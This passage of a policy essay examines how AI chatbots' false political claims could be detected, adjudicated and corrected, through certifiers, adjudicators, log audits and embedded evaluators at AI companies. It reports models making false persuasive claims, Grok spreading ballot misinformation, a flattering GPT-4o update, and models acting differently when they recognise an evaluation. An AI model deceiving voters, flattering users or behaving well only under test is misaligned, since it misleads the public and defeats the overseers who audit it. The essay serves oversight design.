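| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% |
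| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing the constitution, yet two in five of the model's claims were false. The participants had not asked for a one-sided argument, so the exception for persuasive writing does not seem to excuse the false claims. The test was deliberately harsh, and all four models are now old. But GPT-5.2 was given the same instructions and mostly argued against the theories, so a company could evidently build a capable model that resisted such instructions.

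Companies publish some results on factual accuracy and honesty when they release a model, but neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's sets a maximum rate of false claims. A legislature could leave the wording of these standards to the companies and require each to report how often its model makes false claims when a campaign tells it to persuade. The test would have to use the instructions a campaign would give, because a model that answers a voter's neutral question accurately may be much less accurate when told to persuade that voter.

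## Who could judge whether an AI was honest

A company that reports how often its chatbot makes false claims can choose easy questions, so an outsider has to check the result. Somebody also has to rule on the worst individual statements. Evans and colleagues propose that certification bodies assess whole systems and adjudication bodies rule on disputed statements. They reason that enforcing a standard requires a way to detect violations or a way for companies to show credibly that they comply.

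Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells a voter that a candidate was convicted of fraud. An adjudicator needs that conversation and the court records, and must rule quickly. A certifier would test how often the chatbot invents convictions when instructed to attack a rival. Testing takes longer and requires access to the chatbot, but it can happen months before the campaign. South Australia's commissioner does only the adjudicator's job.

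It is safer to have one body certify chatbots and another check their honesty afterwards. A body that had certified a chatbot would look careless if it later found the chatbot inventing criminal convictions, so it would have a motive to excuse the false claims.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Speed | Access to evidence | Capacity | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission | Good where voters trust it | Days, sometimes weeks | Mostly what complainants supply | Small, and busiest during elections | Depends on the law; often none for complainants |
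| Courts | Usually the strongest | Months, unless the law sets a deadline | Can order companies to hand over records | A few cases at a time | Built in |
| Specialist regulator | Depends on who appoints its head and sets its budget | Can test systems before a campaign | Whatever the law gives it | Needs expensive technical staff | To a court, if the law allows |
| Independent auditors | Depends on who chooses, pays and admits them | Weeks or months | Whatever the company grants, unless a law requires more | A few small organisations | None unless a law or contract provides one |
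| The AI company | None | Can act at once | Complete | Large | Internal only |
| Automated fact-checker | Depends on who builds and instructs it | Seconds | Public sources and whatever else it receives | Almost unlimited | Needs a human to hear it |

None of the possible judges does well on every criterion, but they could share the work. An election commission could rule on false statements about how to vote and on invented facts about candidates, with a fast appeal to a court. A specialist regulator could certify campaign chatbots between elections, using auditors it chooses. Automated fact-checkers could pick out claims for people to examine. The company would preserve the evidence and correct the errors, but would not decide whether it had broken the rule.

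An episode from 2024 supports giving the commission a role. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race that July, Grok falsely told users that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states. Five secretaries of state, who run elections in their states, wrote to Elon Musk in August, and Grok later began directing people with election questions to an official voting website. The officials could recognise the error immediately because they administered the deadlines. But they had no power to order a correction, and they would have been poorly equipped to estimate how often Grok was wrong on other subjects.

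### Political capture

Evans and colleagues' warning about political capture applies most strongly to a regulator, because a captured regulator could influence every answer a chatbot gives on a subject. They also worry that an official verdict could accidentally become an orthodoxy that AI systems repeat long after the evidence has changed. They would therefore let AI systems propose unconventional theories, keep adjudicators from relying too heavily on precedent, and aim the rules at egregious untruths.

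An adjudicator can follow earlier rulings on what "misleading" means but assess the facts of each case afresh. For example, a finding that ambulance ramping was falling in February 2022 should not decide a case about a claim made two years later. This approach resolves the apparent conflict between the advice on precedent and the case for published reasons, which help a commissioner treat similar ads alike.

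American politics has since tested this warning twice. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty. Few people would object to that. The order also requires the models to be neutral and not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The government thus took on the job of judging neutrality while using its opponents' ideas as its example of bias. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would actually make companies conform to the administration's ideology.

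The first official guidance was milder. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that it resembled the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts and used the word "woke" only when citing the order's name. Agencies still had to review their existing contracts and change those that did not comply, according to GovExec (2025), and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules.

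The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, then drafted a standard contract clause. Technology companies objected to its "unbiased AI principles", among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly dropped that phrase and the ban on building in partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factually.

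The clause also expanded the government's powers. Officials may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". They may suspend it at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes its model substantially more biased or less truthful. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own contract templates. Its memo describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

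So the written standard became more moderate while the discretion to enforce it grew. A company that doesn't know what the "other factors" are has a reason to guess what officials want to hear. The clause does not prove that anyone has abused this discretion, and a government may reasonably decline to buy a tool that gives it bad answers. The clause covers only models that the government buys, but running a separate version for one customer costs money, so a company might find it easier to change the model everybody uses.

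In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last. According to the Jerusalem Post, the prompt was "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." Bailey called the answers contrary to historical facts and claimed authority over them under his power to protect consumers from fraud and false advertising, though the case involved no purchase.

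A South Australian commissioner would probably have dismissed that complaint immediately. The prompt called for an opinion, and nobody can prove from the record which president was third best on antisemitism. An adjudicator could rule on an invented quotation that a chatbot used to support its ranking, but Bailey objected to the ranking itself.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that in March 2025 Congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies for evidence that the Biden administration had pushed them to restrict their AI products' lawful speech. Kazaryan and Haek, who write on free speech, point out that Bailey had himself accused that administration in court of "jawboning", or using informal threats to suppress speech. Bailey left office that September, and his letters do not seem to have led to any public penalty.

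Bailey needed no law on truthful AI to make his threat, because consumer law was broad enough to give him an argument. Politicians can therefore put pressure on companies over chatbot answers even where no adjudicator exists. A narrow law could protect companies if it stated that rankings and other opinions were lawful and took enforcement away from elected officials. That protection would depend on the adjudicator's independence. Parliament could appoint the head of the adjudicator for a single fixed term, with votes from more than one party, and the adjudicator could publish its test questions after each election so that outsiders could check whether it had asked equally hard questions about every party.

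### Finding falsehoods that nobody reports

Voters rarely notice or report a chatbot's false claims, so an examiner has to look for them. One way is to test the chatbot by posing as voters of different ages, locations and political views. This invades nobody's privacy, and the examiner can repeat a question thousands of times.

But a system may behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. An operator could also recognise an examiner's accounts and give those accounts a better-behaved model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. The examiner therefore needs some record of what the chatbot told real voters.

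A retained log provides that record but considerably reduces privacy. People may tell a chatbot how they plan to vote, or mention an illness or their immigration status while asking about a policy. Removing names helps, but someone who mentions being the only pharmacist in a small town is still easy to identify.

The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how logs kept for one purpose can serve another. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. That general duty ended in September. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Sampling and removing identifying details made disclosure acceptable to the court, but people who had discussed private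 matters with ChatGPT had no say in the decision.

A state agency that stored voters' political conversations would be more worrying than a newspaper's lawyers. It would be better if the company held the logs and auditors examined samples on its premises. Software could extract the factual claims, and a person would read the surrounding conversation only when a claim looked wrong. For a campaign's chatbot, the company should keep a complete log until the deadline for challenging the election has passed. Political questions are a tiny share of a general assistant's use, so auditors could rely more on test conversations there and keep only a small sample of real ones.

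Auditors also need to know that the company has not altered the logs. Each night the company could send the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole log file. Changing even one word later would change the code, so the regulator could detect the edit without holding the conversations.

The examiner cannot tell from a hash whether the company left out conversations before computing it. The examiner could check by looking for its own test conversations in the log. If the company had omitted 2 percent of conversations at random and the examiner had run 200 test conversations, the chance that all 200 would appear is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. A dishonest company would be more likely to omit the conversations that embarrassed it, so some of the tests should use questions that tend to produce false answers.

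### How well automated fact-checkers judge political claims

People cannot read enough of these logs, so AI will have to do much of the first screening. Tests from 2025 suggest that it works best when it is given good evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already rated. The standard models did poorly. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's ratings were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles more than tripled their score, on average, on a common measure of classification performance.

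The main difficulty was apparently finding the right evidence. But the summaries came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to match, which made the task unusually easy. No such summary will exist for a claim that a campaign chatbot has just invented. A regulator could partly compensate by assembling official records before the campaign, such as monthly ramping figures and candidates' votes, although these would not help much with an alleged secret plan.

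In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied fact-checks that X users had requested from Grok and from a bot made by Perplexity, an AI search company. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed only about half the time. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers about 55 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time, and the version of Grok available to developers agreed with them about as often.

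Those models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Better models will not remove the disagreement among people, because some of it is about what a claim means. Fact-checkers could disagree about "ramping is worse than ever", for example, because the claim doesn't specify a measure. An adjudicator then needs to know which meaning a voter would take from the words, and a single true-or-false score doesn't show that the claim has more than one.

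A company's own model should not be the only judge of its chatbot, because the two may make the same mistakes. A regulator could use fact-checking models from several developers and send disagreements to a person. The models may still all accept a false claim because they relied on the same wrong news story, so a person should also check a random sample of the claims that every model accepted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine

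AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators mainly study whether powerful models might escape human control, rather than whether chatbots mislead voters, but their work is the closest existing model for an honesty audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

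| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with no announced end | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
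| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected the conclusions |

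Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact them, and an early case showed how much that matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers knew what was missing but still had to trust METR's judgement of it.

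OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) describes them as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but says they fall short of Altman's promise.

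Limited access can prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers warned Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding. A company should not be able to benefit from making an honesty audit inconclusive. If it withholds the logs, the regulator could refuse to certify its chatbot for campaign use.

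Companies would also have less reason for secrecy in an honesty audit. Details of a training method may be valuable to a competitor, but a false statement that a chatbot has already made to a voter is not a trade secret. An auditor should be free to publish the rate of false claims, the test questions, and examples with personal details removed. OpenAI's restriction on internal models would do little harm here, because voters talk to released models. This assumes that a version customised for a campaign counts as released.

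The auditors' independence is harder to secure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access and computing credits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

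That last point undermines Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, who work for a government and whom a bank cannot dismiss. A law could fix this by letting the regulator choose the auditors, funding them through a levy on companies and giving them a right of entry. It could also bar auditors from taking a job with a company they had recently examined. Social ties would be harder to eliminate, because the field has few experts and many know one another.

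### Correcting voters and changing the model

An AI company can send a correction to each account holder who received a false statement, and there is some evidence that this works. In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a corrective conversation reversed the conspiracy beliefs that a chatbot had just created. But the participants were paid to stay and read the correction, and a voter may ignore a message that arrives a week later.

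To send a correction to the right people, the company must keep a record linking conversations to accounts, which conflicts with removing identities from the logs. The company could keep that record itself and give auditors only the anonymised text. Someone who used a chatbot without an account might see the correction on their next visit from the same device, or only in a public notice.

The adjudicator should write the correction, as South Australia's commissioner normally does, and should reserve corrections for serious errors. If every error required one, a chatbot that averaged one false claim per conversation would have to send corrections to almost everybody, and people would stop reading them. The 400 voters who heard a wrong polling date need a correction the same day, but someone who heard a slightly inflated budget figure probably doesn't need one.

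Correcting past conversations does nothing about the next voter to ask the same question, so the company must also change the system. It can do that in several ways:

- It can block an answer or change the chatbot's instructions within hours. Grok's link to a voting website was a change of this kind.
- It can give the chatbot a better source, such as the official list of polling places.
- It can return to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering.
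- It can retrain the model, which takes longer but may reduce a whole class of errors.

A quick fix may work only for the examiner's wording. The company might stop its chatbot from answering "When is the election?" incorrectly, but a voter who asks whether they can still vote on Sunday might still get the same wrong date. An examiner should retest with new wording and related questions, and check that the chatbot has not begun refusing to discuss voting.

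An order to change a model also gives the state more power than an order to withdraw a leaflet. Under a badly written law, an adjudicator who found one false claim about a hospital plan could demand that the chatbot speak more favourably about the government's health policy. The order should identify the false claim and the evidence against it, and let the company decide how to correct it. A court should be able to suspend the order quickly, except perhaps where the error concerns how or when to vote.

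These remedies work less well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot correct the copies already in use. Whoever runs a campaign chatbot on such a copy would have to fix it and contact the voters it misled. An anonymous operator will do neither, and perhaps nobody will find the chatbot's logs.
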